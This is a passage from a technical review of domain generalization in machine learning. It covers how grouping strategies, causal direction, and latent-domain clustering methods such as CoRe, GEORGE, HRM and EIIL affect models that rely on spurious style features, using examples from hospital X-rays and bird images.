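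*Using and understanding cross-validation strategies. Perspectives on Saeb et al* argues that subject-wise splits are not always better. It argues that cross-validation theory assumes a split that is independent of the data, so that training and test data have the same distribution, and that splitting by identity breaks this assumption. If the dataset has few people and they differ greatly, a subject-wise split may also leave the training data without some pattern that appears in the test data. Chaibub Neto and colleagues found signs of this underfitting in their own data, but they argue that including more people reduces the underfitting and that it cannot explain the whole gap between subject-wise and record-wise results. The subject-wise figure is the relevant one for a diagnostic tool that will be used on new patients, even if it is noisy, while a record-wise figure could be appropriate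 for a device that only monitors the people it was trained on.

Groups can also be nested. *Colon Tumor Discrimination Combining Independent Endoscopic Probe-Based Raman Spectroscopy* uses several measurements per biopsy and several biopsies per patient, and recommends splitting the data at the highest level, the patient. By the same reasoning, data from several hospitals should be split by hospital, but that requires the missing domain label.

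### The disease progresses between scans

Core features can change within a group too. Let T be the stage of a disease. It affects what the image shows of the disease, and it can affect style as well, since very ill patients tend to have their scans at the bedside:

```
ID ─────► C ◄───── T ─────► S
```

If the label only records whether the patient has pneumonia, a faint shadow on Monday and a dense one on Friday belong to the same group. The penalty then discourages the model from using the density of the shadow.

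In the numerical example, let σ² be the within-group variance of C, and suppose that C and S vary independently within groups. The penalty becomes λ(w_c²σ² + w_s²τ²), and the ratio of the fitted weights is

$$\frac{w_s}{w_c} = \frac{1+\lambda\sigma^2}{1+\lambda\tau^2}.$$

CoRe therefore reduces the relative weight of style only if style varies more within groups than the core feature does. The table gives the weights for λ = 10. The last column shows how much the prediction changes if style shifts by 2 units.

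| Groups | σ² | τ² | Core weight | Style weight | Change in prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | – | – | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |
| Stable disease, varied style | 0 | 1 | 0.48 | 0.04 | 0.09 |
| Stable disease, one hospital | 0 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.31 | 0.63 |
| Changing disease, varied style | 0.5 | 1 | 0.13 | 0.07 | 0.14 |
| Changing disease, one hospital | 0.5 | 0.01 | 0.08 | 0.44 | 0.88 |

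The last row covers a patient whose disease changes while every scan comes from the same machine. In this case, the penalty makes the model depend more on style than it would with no penalty, and increasing λ makes the ratio worse.

The result can be just as bad when core and style change together. A pneumothorax is a collapsed lung, and doctors often treat it with a chest drain, a tube that lets the trapped air escape. According to *Look What the Probes Dragged In!*, Oakden-Rayner and colleagues found that a network for detecting pneumothorax had an AUC of 0.940 on images with drains and 0.770 on images without. Grouping images from before and after a drain is inserted could teach a model to ignore the collapse as well as the drain, because the drain also lets the lung expand again.

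Suppose the visible collapse is 2 units before treatment and 1 unit afterwards, and let S be 1 if a drain is present and 0 otherwise. The scores are 2w_c before and w_c + w_s after. If both images have the label pneumothorax, the penalty is zero only when w_s = w_c. The drain must then raise the score by as much as the smaller collapse lowers it, so the pair reinforces the shortcut.

Finer labels help. Chaibub Neto and colleagues note that one person's data can include both mild and severe stages of a disease. If the label records the stage, grouping by label and ID keeps those stages apart. Restricting groups to scans taken close together also makes it more likely that the disease is unchanged, but two scans from the same afternoon probably come from the same machine. A shorter interval therefore lowers both σ² and τ², and whether the ratio improves depends on which falls faster.

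### Hospitals see different people

In CoRe's graph, the domain affects identity only through the label. Among patients with pneumonia, every hospital should therefore see the same mix of people. Real hospitals specialize, and they serve different populations, which adds an arrow from D to ID:

```
D ─────► ID ─────► C
│
▼
Δ ─────► S
```

The distribution of core features is still stable given both label and identity, but not given the label alone. For example, suppose a shadow is visible in 95% of advanced pneumonia cases and 50% of early ones at every hospital. At a hospital where 80% of pneumonia cases are advanced, the shadow is visible in 86% of all pneumonia cases. At a hospital where only 20% are advanced, it is visible in 59%. A detector that relies only on the shadow would miss a much larger share of cases at the second hospital.

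CoRe does not guarantee robustness to changes in the mix of labels and identities, because the shifts it considers change only the style given label and identity. In the pneumonia data, the mix of patients differed greatly between hospitals. Patients at Mount Sinai were 63 years old on average and mostly inpatients, while those in Indiana averaged 50 and were all outpatients. Zech and colleagues acknowledge that they lacked the detailed patient information needed to separate the possible causes of the hospital effects.

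With good repeats, CoRe can still remove style in this situation, because it compares each person only with themselves. Methods that compare different people with the same label across hospitals are at greater risk. A common approach is to look for a representation Φ(X) whose distribution given the label is the same in every domain. *Domain Generalization using Causal Matching* gives an example in which this condition holds perfectly but the model still fails.

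Each input has two parts, X₁ = C + S and X₂ = S, and the label is 1 whenever C is at least zero. Style is constant within each domain. Values are uniformly distributed within the ranges in the table.

| Domain | S | C if Y = 1 | C if Y = 0 | X₁ if Y = 1 | X₁ if Y = 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training 1 | 1 | 1 to 3 | −2 to 0 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
| Training 2 | 2 | 0 to 2 | −3 to −1 | 2 to 4 | −1 to 1 |
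| Test | 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 | 0 to 2 | −2 to 0 |

In training, the change in people exactly cancels the change in style, so X₁ has the same distribution given the label in both domains. A classifier that predicts 1 when X₁ is at least 1.5 gets every training example right. On the test domain, it finds only 25% of the positives, and its overall accuracy is 62.5%. The representation X₁ − X₂ equals C and is always correct, but its distribution given the label differs between the training domains. Requiring that distribution to be the same across training domains would therefore rule out X₁ − X₂ and allow X₁.

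Observing one object in both training domains would solve the problem. Its X₁ and X₂ both rise by 1 from the first domain to the second, so a linear score stays constant only if it depends on X₁ − X₂. Observing the object twice within one domain would not help, because style is constant there and the two observations would be identical.

The paper also uses an artificial dataset to test methods that match distributions. The dataset has one stable feature and one simpler feature whose link to the label changes. Ordinary training reached 57.6% accuracy on the new domain, and the best method that matched distributions given the label reached 64.7%. Penalizing differences between examples that came from different domains but had the same stable feature value raised accuracy to 77.8%. This last method used the true stable feature to choose the matches, so its result shows that correct matches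 help, but not how to find them.

### The right constraint depends on the causal direction

Whether to compare distributions given the label or regardless of the label is a question of its own. Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021), in *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, start from a recorded variable Z that should not affect the prediction, such as the sentiment of a product review. Let X(z) be the input we would have seen if Z had been z and all else had stayed the same. A predictor is counterfactually invariant to Z if

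$$f(X(z)) = f(X(z')) \quad \text{for all } z, z'.$$

Ordinary data contain only one version of each input, so nobody can check this equation directly. Veitch and colleagues therefore derive conditions that every invariant predictor must satisfy in the observed data. These conditions depend on the causal direction and on why Y and Z are associated. The association can come from confounding or from selection, where Y and Z both affect which examples enter the dataset.

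| Causal direction | Source of the association | Condition on an invariant predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Label causes input | Confounding or selection | f(X) independent of Z given Y |
| Input causes label | Confounding, no selection | f(X) independent of Z |
| Input causes label | Selection, no confounding | f(X) independent of Z given Y |

The last row also requires the association to be purely spurious, meaning that once we know Z and the part of the input that Z does not affect, the rest of the input adds no information about the label.

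In the pneumonia data, enforcing the wrong condition can make a model rely on the hospital token. Let Z record which hospital's token is in the image, and treat the disease as a cause of the image. A perfect detector outputs 1 for patients with pneumonia and 0 for everyone else. Given the label, its output does not depend on the token, as the first row requires. But its average output is 0.342 at Mount Sinai and 0.012 at NIH, so it violates the condition in the second row. We could make the averages equal by subtracting 0.33 from the score whenever the Mount Sinai token is present, but that would make the detector rely on the token.

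The causal direction is reversed when the task is to predict whether readers will find a review helpful, because the text influences the votes and so the input causes the label. Suppose books receive both more positive reviews and more helpful votes than other products. A predictor based only on how informative the text is can be independent of sentiment across all reviews. Among reviews that readers found helpful, however, the uninformative ones are more likely to be about books and therefore more likely to be positive. This makes the predictor and sentiment dependent among reviews with the same label, so a penalty on that dependence would count against a predictor that ignores sentiment.

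Veitch and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning BERT, a pretrained language model, with a penalty for violating one of the two conditions. In one experiment, they altered the words "the" and "a" in clothing reviews so that the spelling correlated with the review score. The score causes the text in this case, so the condition given the label is the right one. After training with the matching penalty, switching the spelling changed the predicted label in only 1.4% of reviews. With the mismatched penalty, the lowest rate was 2.8%, and reaching it greatly reduced accuracy.

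The mismatch did more harm with real sentiment words. The task was to predict whether a product belonged to the clothing category, and the test swapped positive and negative adjectives. The mismatched penalty made the model more sensitive to these swaps than using no penalty. In a task that required judging how two sentences relate, where negation words are a well-known shortcut, the matching penalty greatly improved worst-group accuracy, but the mismatched penalty did not improve it.

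A predictor can satisfy the right condition without being invariant, because the condition constrains distributions rather than individual inputs. Veitch and colleagues also assume that the part of the input unaffected by Z is statistically independent of Z or, in the anticausal case, independent of Z given the label. If hospitals see different people, this assumption fails for the token, and Veitch and colleagues warn that the method then discards more information than necessary.

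True pairs of images, which differ only in style, avoid much of this difficulty. An invariant predictor gives both images the same score whether the label causes the image or the image causes the label. The causal direction matters when a method has no such pairs and has to compare groups of different people.

### Second scans do not happen at random

A person contributes to CoRe's penalty only if there are at least two images of them with the same label. Let R indicate whether there are. Illness makes another scan more likely, and hospitals have different policies on follow-up:

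```
Y ─────► R ◄───── D
```

Zech and colleagues used data with about 3.6 images per patient at NIH and 3.3 at Mount Sinai, but only 1.03 in Indiana. If we pooled all three, Indiana would supply 2.4% of the images and at most 0.1% of the repeated observations. The Indiana data lack patient identifiers and only show which images belong to the same examination, so any repeats there would come from the same machine on the same day.

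Requiring many repeats makes the selection stronger, because people who record their voice a hundred times for a study are unlikely to be typical. Chaibub Neto and colleagues drew their voice recordings from a smartphone study with thousands of participants. Their matched sample had 240 men when they required at least 10 recordings, 42 when they required 50, and 22 when they required 100.

Selection can also create correlations that do not exist among patients in general. Suppose half of all patients are sick, and half of both the sick and the healthy have their first scan on a portable machine. Doctors order a second scan for 90% of those who are sick or had a portable scan, perhaps because portable images are less clear, and for 10% of the rest. Among patients with two scans, 50% of the sick and 90% of the healthy had their first on a portable machine. A model trained only on these patients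 would learn that portable scans indicate good health.

CoRe limits this damage by keeping people with a single image in the ordinary loss, but its penalty still reflects only the people with repeat images. In a linear model, if the penalty removes a feature's influence for those people, it removes it for everyone. But a neural network can learn to ignore a scanner's contrast in diseased lungs and still react to it in healthy ones if hardly any healthy patients had a second scan. The gender experiment may have had a mild version of this problem, since CoRe's relative gain was smallest when all the repeated photographs showed men.

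If the chance of a repeat depends only on the label, we can estimate that chance and give more weight to groups from the label with fewer repeats. Weighting cannot replace groups that do not exist. If the chance also depends on a hidden domain, weighting cannot correct for that effect because we do not know which groups are underrepresented.

### Repeats across sites

The most direct remedy is to record the same people at several sites within a short time, which increases τ² and keeps σ² small. Luu and Tuchinov describe a study by Navarro-González and colleagues that scanned the same 20 people on eight brain scanners. Networks gave stable results across the scanners only when trained with anatomical or age labels. Luu and Tuchinov also describe FEATMAP, a method that uses paired scans of the same people to correct a network's features for scanner effects.

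Patients who transfer between hospitals are a flawed source of such pairs, even though using their existing scans requires no extra scanning. People often transfer because their condition has changed, so the two scans may differ in core features, and the patients who transfer are a selected group. Planned repeat scans avoid both problems, but a study of healthy volunteers would not show whether a scanner alters the appearance of diseased tissue differently from that of healthy tissue.

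Without repeats across sites, one could try to erase the site from the features instead. Luu and Tuchinov tested this on eight sets of features from 17 public brain MRI datasets. All eight could be used to recognize the type of MRI scan within each dataset, but most failed on a dataset left out of training. Four standard methods for removing or aligning the dataset signal never improved the results on new datasets.

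To find out why, they measured the direction in feature space that separates one type of scan from the others within each dataset. If datasets differed only by a constant shift, these directions would agree, and subtracting each dataset's average would solve the problem. In most of the representations, the directions disagreed and subtracting the average did not help. This also matters for CoRe, whose Theorem 1 assumes that style adds the same pattern to every image. If a scanner changes different kinds of image in different ways, repeats of one kind may not be enough to correct another. The evidence comes mainly from scan types, with sex as a second label, so it may not apply to diagnosis.

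### Controlled copies

Altered copies of an image can also supply variation that the original groups lack. The analyst chooses how strongly the style varies. For example, to protect against a shift of 2 units with ξ = 4, the style should vary across copies with a standard deviation of at least 1 unit. The analyst can also make copies for every label and every hospital, so that sick patients do not dominate the groups.

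Kaddour and colleagues describe augmentation as an intervention on style that breaks its association with the label. But, as in the compression experiment, someone has to know which differences to imitate. This is hard for hospital X-rays because most regions of the image contain traces of the hospital. Training on copies with different tokens would teach a model to ignore the token but not the other traces. Kaddour and colleagues also warn that the usual division into style and content assumes no hidden confounders between the groups of variables, which is hard to justify in medical imaging.

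### Checking the groups before training

We can check the data for signs of several of these problems. If device names or dates exist for even some images, we can count the groups that include more than one device and measure how far apart in time their images were taken. A table of repeats by label shows whether one diagnosis dominates. Plotting the difference between two images of a patient against the time between them can reveal gradual change in the patient, provided the machine stayed the same.

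We can divide the variance of a measurable feature, such as brightness or resolution, into variance between people and variance within each person. Ugail and colleagues did this for 630 features of brain activity, recorded from 15 people in four sessions over 199 days. On average, identity accounted for 70.2% of the variance and the session for 2.4%, leaving 27.4%. If everything that varied within a person were style, τ would be about 0.55 of a feature's overall standard deviation, and ξ = 4 would cover shifts of up to about 1.1 standard deviations. For features near the top of the range, where identity accounted for 91.3% of the variance, the limit would be about 0.6 standard deviations. We could compare such limits with the difference between two known devices before deciding whether the groups are useful.

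Core features should be stable within a group, so low within-group variance is a warning only for a feature that we already believe to be style. For an unknown feature, low variance is ambiguous, because a style feature that never changes within a group looks exactly like a core feature. *Adaptation of Foundation Models in Medical Image Analysis* therefore treats deliberately changing a suspected cue, or recording the same tissue under different conditions, as stronger evidence of a shortcut than anything we can infer from the features alone.

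## Can the missing domains be recovered by clustering the data?

Clustering can recover the missing domains if differences between domains account for most of the variation in the features it compares. In images of objects they often don't, because a photo of a dog differs more from a photo of a chair than from a painting of a dog. The pooled data alone don't determine the right split, so every clustering method adds an assumption about how domains differ.

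### Keeping object class out of the clusters

*Discovering Latent Domains for Multisource Domain Adaptation* (Hoffman, Kulis and colleagues, 2012) uses the class labels to stop the clusters from following object class. Suppose an image search returns photographs and line drawings of people and bicycles. Ordinary clustering into two groups would probably separate the people from the bicycles. The method first clusters the images within each class, which ideally gives drawn people, photographed people, drawn bicycles and photographed bicycles. It then clusters the centres of these groups into domains, requiring each domain to contain exactly one group from every class. The two steps alternate until the clusters stop changing.

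Hoffman and colleagues then use the discovered domains to adapt a classifier to a new target domain that has some labelled images. They learn a separate transformation between each discovered domain and the target. To classify a new image, they weight each domain's prediction by the probability that the image belongs to that domain.

Hoffman and colleagues tested their clustering method by mixing pairs of image collections with known sources. It clearly beat two other clustering methods on seven of ten pairs. It could not separate product photographs from rotated and mirrored copies of them, because the two sets had very similar features. On web images with no known domains, the best accuracy was 44%, compared with about 40% for a single transformation. Both figures are optimistic because they compared settings on the test data.

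In *Reshaping Visual Datasets for Domain Adaptation*, Gong, Grauman and Sha (2013) look for the split that makes the domains' image distributions as different as possible. They map every image to a point in a high-dimensional space, average the points in each domain, and maximize the distances between the averages. To avoid splitting the images by class, they require every domain to have nearly the same class proportions as the whole dataset. They choose the number of domains using the cross-validated accuracy of classifiers trained within each domain, since very small domains contain too little data to learn from.

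Over five adaptation tasks, the domains found by Gong and colleagues gave an average accuracy of 44.1%, compared with 42.3% for pooling the data and 39.3% for the domains found by Hoffman and colleagues' method. With a different way of combining the domain classifiers, accuracy on Gong and colleagues' domains fell to 40.6%, so even good domains can give lower accuracy than pooling, depending on how the classifiers are combined.

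Requiring equal class proportions would rule out the correct answer in the pneumonia data, because pneumonia was much more common at Mount Sinai than at NIH. Hoffman and colleagues use a weaker requirement, that each hospital have some images of each class.

Later work searched for domains inside a neural network. *Boosting Domain Adaptation by Discovering Latent Domains* (2018) still needs images from the target domain during training. *Domain Generalization Using a Mixture of Multiple Latent Domains* (Matsuura and Harada, 2019) does not. Matsuura and Harada cluster images by features that mostly describe style, so that the clusters don't reflect class. An early layer of an image network produces maps of where simple patterns, such as edges and colours, occur. They use only the mean and standard deviation of each map, which discards the positions of the patterns and so most of the object's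 shape.

The method groups these statistics with k-means, a standard algorithm that assigns each point to the nearest cluster centre. A second network learns to predict an image's cluster from the classifier's features, while the classifier learns features that make this prediction difficult. The method repeats the clustering after every pass through the data.

The table gives accuracy, in per cent, on PACS, which contains photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches. Each method is trained on three of these domains and tested on the fourth, and its accuracy is averaged over the four choices of test domain.

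| Training method | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Pooled data | 72.3 |
| Clusters of ordinary network features | 72.5 |
| Clusters of style statistics, computed once | 73.6 |
| True domain labels | 74.1 |
| Clusters of style statistics, updated during training | 74.4 |

The result depended mostly on the choice of features. The clusters overlapped strongly with the true domains and only slightly with the object classes. Their 0.3-point advantage over the true labels is too small to show that the clusters are better. All versions except pooling also include an extra loss term that encourages confident predictions. On VLCS, where all four domains are photographs, using three clusters raised accuracy only from 73.4% to 73.7%.

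Hiding the cluster from the classifier's features is also risky when label frequencies differ between clusters, because even a perfect detector's output then gives some information about which cluster an example came from.

### When clusters follow object type

This example shows what happens when clusters capture the wrong variation. Two photographers, each representing a domain, photograph waterbirds and landbirds in equal numbers. The core feature is bill shape, and the style feature is the background. Half of each photographer's birds are large and half are small, and bill shape is easier to judge on a large bird. A clustering algorithm separates the birds by size. The table gives the percentage of pictures in which each feature matches the label.

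| Part of the data | Bill shape | Background |
|---|---|---|
| Photographer A | 80 | 95 |
| Photographer B | 80 | 75 |
| Cluster of large birds | 90 | 85 |
| Cluster of small birds | 70 | 85 |

Suppose the learner can use either bill shape or background. If the photographers are used as domains, it chooses bill shape, because the relation between bill shape and the label is the same for every photographer. If the size clusters are used instead, it chooses background, because the background's relation to the label appears constant across clusters while that of bill shape appears to vary. In a new place where the background matches the label only 10% of the time, a learner that uses background is 10% accurate, compared with 80% for one that uses bill shape.

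A neural network can also detect the bird's size. The image then determines the cluster, so a network that uses every feature automatically satisfies IRM's condition. The best predictor for the pooled data has an IRM penalty of zero, even though it uses the background. This problem affects any clusters computed from images alone, as well as true domain labels when the image reveals the domain, as most of the hospital X-rays do.

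### Clusters within each class

GEORGE, which Sohoni and colleagues introduced in 2020, looks for hidden subgroups within each class. It trains an ordinary ERM model, clusters the model's internal features separately for each class, and uses the clusters as groups in GroupDRO. For waterbirds, one cluster would ideally contain birds on water and the other birds on land. This is plausible because an ERM model that relies on the background will represent the two backgrounds differently.

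Clustering within each class prevents the clusters from simply matching the label, but they can still correspond to object type. In the bird example, splitting each class by size gives four groups. The background matches the label 85% of the time in every group, while bill shape matches it only 70% of the time for small birds. GroupDRO would therefore favor a classifier that uses the background, because its worst-group accuracy is higher.

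*Discovering Latent Groups for Robust Classification* (Garg, Aïvodji and colleagues, 2026) compares GEORGE with several other methods. One of them, ExMap, clusters heatmaps that show which parts of an image influenced a model's prediction. A prediction based on the background should produce a different heatmap from one based on the bird. The table gives worst-group accuracy in per cent.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA | Coloured digits, five classes | Digits with few 8s |
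|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 63.3 | 40.3 | 0.0 | 93.9 |
| GEORGE | 76.2 | 53.7 | 76.4 | 95.7 |
| ExMap | 92.5 | 84.4 | – | 96.7 |
| GroupDRO with true groups | 90.7 | 89.3 | 78.5 | 96.8 |

GEORGE closed almost the whole gap between ERM and GroupDRO on coloured digits, but only about half of it on Waterbirds and a quarter on CelebA. A digit's colour is probably easier to isolate than a background or a person's gender. In the last column, the task is to separate digits 0 to 4 from digits 5 to 9, and the hidden group is the rare digit 8, so clusters that follow object type are useful.

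Many of these numbers come from earlier papers, so differences in tuning may explain some of the gaps. GEORGE also did worse than ERM on photographs of skin lesions, where coloured patches appear mostly beside benign lesions. Its overall AUC was 0.927, compared with 0.957 for ERM. When Garg and colleagues excluded the images with patches, GEORGE's AUC was 0.912 and ERM's was 0.922.

### Clustering the relation between style and label

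Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, cluster examples by how their features relate to the label. Two examples with identical features can then land in different clusters because their labels differ, which avoids the problem with clusters computed from images alone. Their method, heterogeneous risk minimization (HRM), works on tables of recorded features and alternates between clustering and invariant learning:

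1. Treat every feature as potentially unstable.
2. Fit several regression models that predict the label from the unstable features, and assign each example to the model that fits it best.
3. Use the clusters as environments to select features that predict well and have a stable relation to the label.
4. Treat the remaining features as unstable and return to step 2.

In step 2, let s_i be the unstable features of example i, f_j the regression model for cluster j, and q_j the cluster's share of the data. The probability that the example belongs to cluster j is

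$$P(j \mid s_i,y_i) = \frac{q_j \exp\left(-(y_i-f_j(s_i))^2/2\sigma^2\right)}{\sum_k q_k \exp\left(-(y_i-f_k(s_i))^2/2\sigma^2\right)}.$$

The noise level σ controls how much of an example's probability goes to the model that predicts it best. HRM alternates between updating these probabilities and refitting the models.

Step 3 multiplies each feature by a number between 0 and 1, which acts as a soft on-off switch, and trains a predictor on the result. Besides the ordinary loss and a charge for each feature used, the objective contains the penalty

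$$\lambda\,\mathrm{trace}\left(\mathrm{Var}_e\left(\nabla_\theta R^e\right)\right).$$

The gradient shows how to change the predictor's parameters θ to reduce the loss in environment e. The penalty is large if these changes differ between clusters.

HRM can improve even on correct environment labels if they are too coarse. Liu and colleagues give the example of cats and dogs in two photo collections. In both collections, 90% of cats are in water and 90% of dogs are on grass. The photographer's signature "Irma" appears on 90% of the cats in one collection and 10% in the other. Comparing the collections shows that the signature is unstable, but not that the background is. Splitting each collection into its common and rare combinations shows that both are unstable.

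### What HRM assumes

The central assumption is that the relation between style and label varies more between environments than the relation between core features and label. Liu and colleagues express this through the benefit of adding the core features C to a predictor that already uses the style features S:

$$I^c_{i,j}(Y;C\mid S) \ge \max\left\{I_i(Y;C\mid S),\, I_j(Y;C\mid S)\right\}$$

On the right, I_i measures how much C reduces the prediction loss for a predictor trained and tested in environment i. The left side measures the same reduction for a predictor trained in environment j and tested in environment i. The core features should help more when the predictor moves to another environment, because the style features become less reliable there.

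From this, Liu and colleagues prove that environments differ at least as much in the relation between S and Y as in the relation between all the features and Y. This is why, before the next round of clustering, step 4 removes the features that look stable. The proof requires only the comparison with I_i. In the earlier two-feature example, this weaker condition holds whether X₁ or X₂ is the core feature, and the full condition fails in both cases, so neither condition distinguishes the two processes.

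Suppose we run HRM on that example with two clusters and a small σ. The best pair of models predicts that Y equals X₂ in one cluster, which holds 85% of the examples, and the opposite of X₂ in the other. This is the same split that misled EIIL on MCOLOR. Splitting on X₁ or on the label itself would also allow perfect predictions, but the mixture fits best when one cluster is as large as possible. X₁ again looks stable, so step 3 selects it. Clustering on X₂ alone then gives the same split, so HRM settles on X₁, which is correct only if X₁ rather than X₂ is core.

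This is consistent with the paper's guarantee. Liu and colleagues prove that the invariant learner succeeds if the environments are correct, and that a suitable split exists if the invariant features are known. Neither result ensures that the alternation reaches the right answer from a bad start.

They also assume that Y is a function of the core features plus noise that is independent of all the features. If this holds exactly, style adds no information about Y once we know the core features, and a sufficiently flexible pooled regression with enough data would already be invariant.

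In one of their simulations, the label affects the style features, which breaks this condition, but HRM still does well. The table shows prediction error with five core and five style features. The first column is a training environment, and the second is the test environment that differs most from the training data.

| Method | Environment labels | Training error | Test error |
|---|---|---|---|
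| ERM | No | 0.238 | 0.980 |
| EIIL | No | 0.043 | 3.512 |
| IRM | Yes | 0.287 | 0.504 |
| HRM, one round | No | 0.455 | 0.533 |
| HRM | No | 0.316 | 0.335 |

Repeating the rounds matters. In a version with nine core features and one style feature, a single round did worse than ERM, with a test error of 1.430 against 0.689, while the full method reached 0.320. Liu and colleagues also tested insurance, income and house-price data, and HRM had the best result in 16 of 18 test environments. They created the shift in the insurance data by linking sex to the outcome and reversing the link at test time. The other tests used existing differences, between demographic groups for income and between construction periods for house prices.

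### Extending HRM to images

HRM needs core and style features in separate columns, but every pixel of an image can depend on both. *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) therefore separates them in a space derived from a neural network. For each image, the method, KerHRM, calculates how a small change in each weight would change the network's output. These numbers are called neural tangent features, and a very wide network near its starting weights behaves like a linear model of them. KerHRM compresses the features into a smaller set, which it uses for both clustering and invariant learning.

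Let ψ be an image's compressed features and θ the direction that the invariant predictor uses. Before the next round of clustering, KerHRM removes that direction:

$$\psi_{\text{new}} = \psi - \frac{\langle \psi,\theta\rangle}{\lVert\theta\rVert^2}\theta$$

If ψ = (3, 4) and θ = (1, 0), the new features are (0, 4). Core information that the predictor does not yet use stays in the features and can still influence the clusters. KerHRM also trains the original network so that its outputs change in the direction θ.

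Huang, Liao and colleagues (2023), in *Environment Diversification with Multi-head Neural Network for Invariant Learning*, point out that KerHRM requires a lot of computation for large networks and datasets. They also found that its results vary widely across random seeds, so they report the average of its best five runs alongside the average of all ten. Their method, EDNIL, replaces the regression models with several output layers on a shared network. Each example goes to the output layer that predicts its label best.

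Such a system could reach a perfect fit by having one output layer always predict "waterbird" and another always predict "landbird". The environments would then match the labels and provide no information about style. EDNIL discourages this by penalizing the mutual information between environment and label. In the pneumonia data, however, this would also penalize the true division by hospital, because the hospital predicts the label. EDNIL could still find another split, with equal pneumonia rates across environments but different style-label relations, which might help an invariant learner more than the division by hospital.

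### Clustering whole trajectories

*Environment Inference for Learning Generalizable Dynamical System* (Liu, He and colleagues, 2025) applies clustering by prediction error to systems that change over time. Its method, DynaInfer, takes recorded trajectories, such as predator and prey numbers, without labels showing which trajectories follow the same equations. The model h has parameters θ shared by all environments and parameters φ_e specific to environment e. A penalty on φ_e encourages the model to capture as much as possible with θ.

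DynaInfer assigns trajectory i to the environment whose model best predicts its rate of change:

$$\hat e_i = \arg\min_e \int \left\lVert \frac{dx^i_t}{dt} - h(x^i_t;\theta,\phi_e) \right\rVert^2 dt$$

It then retrains the models on the new assignments and repeats. This works like k-means with a predictive model in place of each cluster centre.

The paper proves that the total loss never rises from one round to the next. Under a further condition on the possible solutions, every decrease after the first round exceeds a fixed amount, so the loss must eventually stop falling. The proof assumes that retraining finds the best parameters each time, which is hard to ensure for a neural network. The proof also does not guarantee that the final assignments match the true environments, since the process can stop at a poor solution, as k-means can.

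In the experiments, though, the assignments quickly converged to the true labels. The table gives the mean squared error on new trajectories, multiplied by 1,000, when DynaInfer uses a learning method called LEADS.

| System | One environment for all | One environment per trajectory | DynaInfer | True labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predators and prey, 9 environments | 74.1 | 0.49 | 0.079 | 0.070 |
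| Chemical reaction, 3 environments | 9.60 | 1.65 | 0.041 | 0.134 |
| Fluid flow, 4 environments | 67.1 | 41.1 | 7.05 | 6.55 |

DynaInfer had a lower error than training with true labels in two of the nine combinations of system and learning method. It fell furthest behind on the predator-prey system, where its error was about six to seven times as high as with true labels for two of the three learning methods.

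The number of environments can also be unknown. DynaInfer usually performed best when the assumed number equalled the true one, and still performed well when the assumed number was too high. When it was too low, DynaInfer did worse than giving every trajectory its own environment, but better than putting them all in one. Liu and colleagues suggest raising the number until performance stops improving.

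DynaInfer has an easier task than an algorithm that clusters single images, because all the points on a trajectory come from the same environment and it can base each assignment on many observations. Its goal also differs from that of invariant prediction, since it keeps a separate component for each environment and uses the start of a new trajectory to choose among them at test time. In a new environment, it needs further training with environment labels.

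## Can a biased model's mistakes reveal useful environments?

A biased model's mistakes can reveal useful environments if the model relies on style features. For example, a bird classifier that relies on the background misclassifies mostly waterbirds on land and landbirds on water, where the background points to the wrong label. If the classifier relies on the bird itself, it makes mistakes on unusual or mislabelled birds, and environments built from those mistakes would make the bird's features look like unreliable predictors of the label.

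### How EIIL builds environments

Environment inference for invariant learning (EIIL), which Creager and colleagues introduced in 2021, has three steps:

1. Train a reference model Φ̃, usually with ERM, and keep it fixed.
2. Give each training example i a probability q_i(e) of belonging to environment e. Adjust these probabilities until the reference model's IRM penalty is as large as possible.
3. Draw each example's environment from its probabilities, then train a new model from scratch with an invariant learner such as IRM or GroupDRO.

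Step 2 solves

$$q^* = \arg\max_q \sum_e \left\lVert \nabla_{w|w=1}\, \tilde R^e(w\cdot\tilde\Phi,\, q)\right\rVert, \qquad \tilde R^e(\Phi,q) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_i q_i(e)\,\ell(\Phi(x_i),y_i).$$

IRM fixes the environments and searches for a model with a small invariance penalty, whereas EIIL fixes the model and searches for environments that make this penalty large. Creager and colleagues also tried alternating between updating the model and updating the environments, but found no benefit.

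With two classes and the logistic loss, we can find the best assignment by hand. Let f_i be the reference model's logit for example i, p_i its probability of label 1, and y_i the true label, 0 or 1. The example contributes (p_i − y_i)f_i to the gradient. For a logit of 2, p_i is 0.88, so the contribution is −0.24 if the label is 1 and 1.76 if it is 0. In general, the contribution is negative when the prediction is correct and positive when it is wrong. Contributions with opposite signs cancel within an environment, so the penalty is largest when one environment contains all the mistakes and the other contains everything else.

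In this setting, EIIL's search therefore amounts to splitting the data by the reference model's mistakes. Creager and colleagues tried a simpler procedure on ColoredMNIST that, in practice, made exactly this split. It reached 69.0% test accuracy, compared with 68.4% for the full search.

### Why splitting by agreement helps

Proposition 1 in the paper concerns a reference model that uses only a binary style feature S. It measures how far a split violates the invariance condition by the average gap

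$$\Delta = \mathbb{E}\left|\,\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\tilde\Phi(X),e_1]-\mathbb{E}[Y\mid\tilde\Phi(X),e_2]\,\right|.$$

The gap reaches its maximum of 1 when one environment contains all the examples where S agrees with the label and the other contains the rest. With this split, every green digit in ColoredMNIST has one label in the first environment and the opposite label in the second. The dataset's original environments have a gap of only 0.1, because colour agrees with the label 80% of the time in one and 90% in the other. Inferred environments can therefore show more clearly than the original ones that colour is unreliable.

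A large gap doesn't guarantee useful environments. Splitting the data by label also gives a gap of 1 but, as with EDNIL, reveals nothing about style. EIIL's penalty happens to avoid this split on ColoredMNIST. If the colour model's confidence matches its 85% accuracy, the contributions of its mistakes and correct predictions cancel within each label.

For Waterbirds, the split by agreement looks like this:

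| Group | Training images | Background agrees with label | Environment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landbirds on land | 3,498 | Yes | 1 |
| Waterbirds on water | 1,057 | Yes | 1 |
| Landbirds on water | 184 | No | 2 |
| Waterbirds on land | 56 | No | 2 |

In the pooled data, 85% of the birds on water are waterbirds, compared with 2% of those on land, so the background strongly predicts the label. With equal total weight on the two environments, waterbirds make up 23% of the birds on either background, and the background no longer helps to predict the label. A learner that has to do well in both environments must rely on features of the bird itself.

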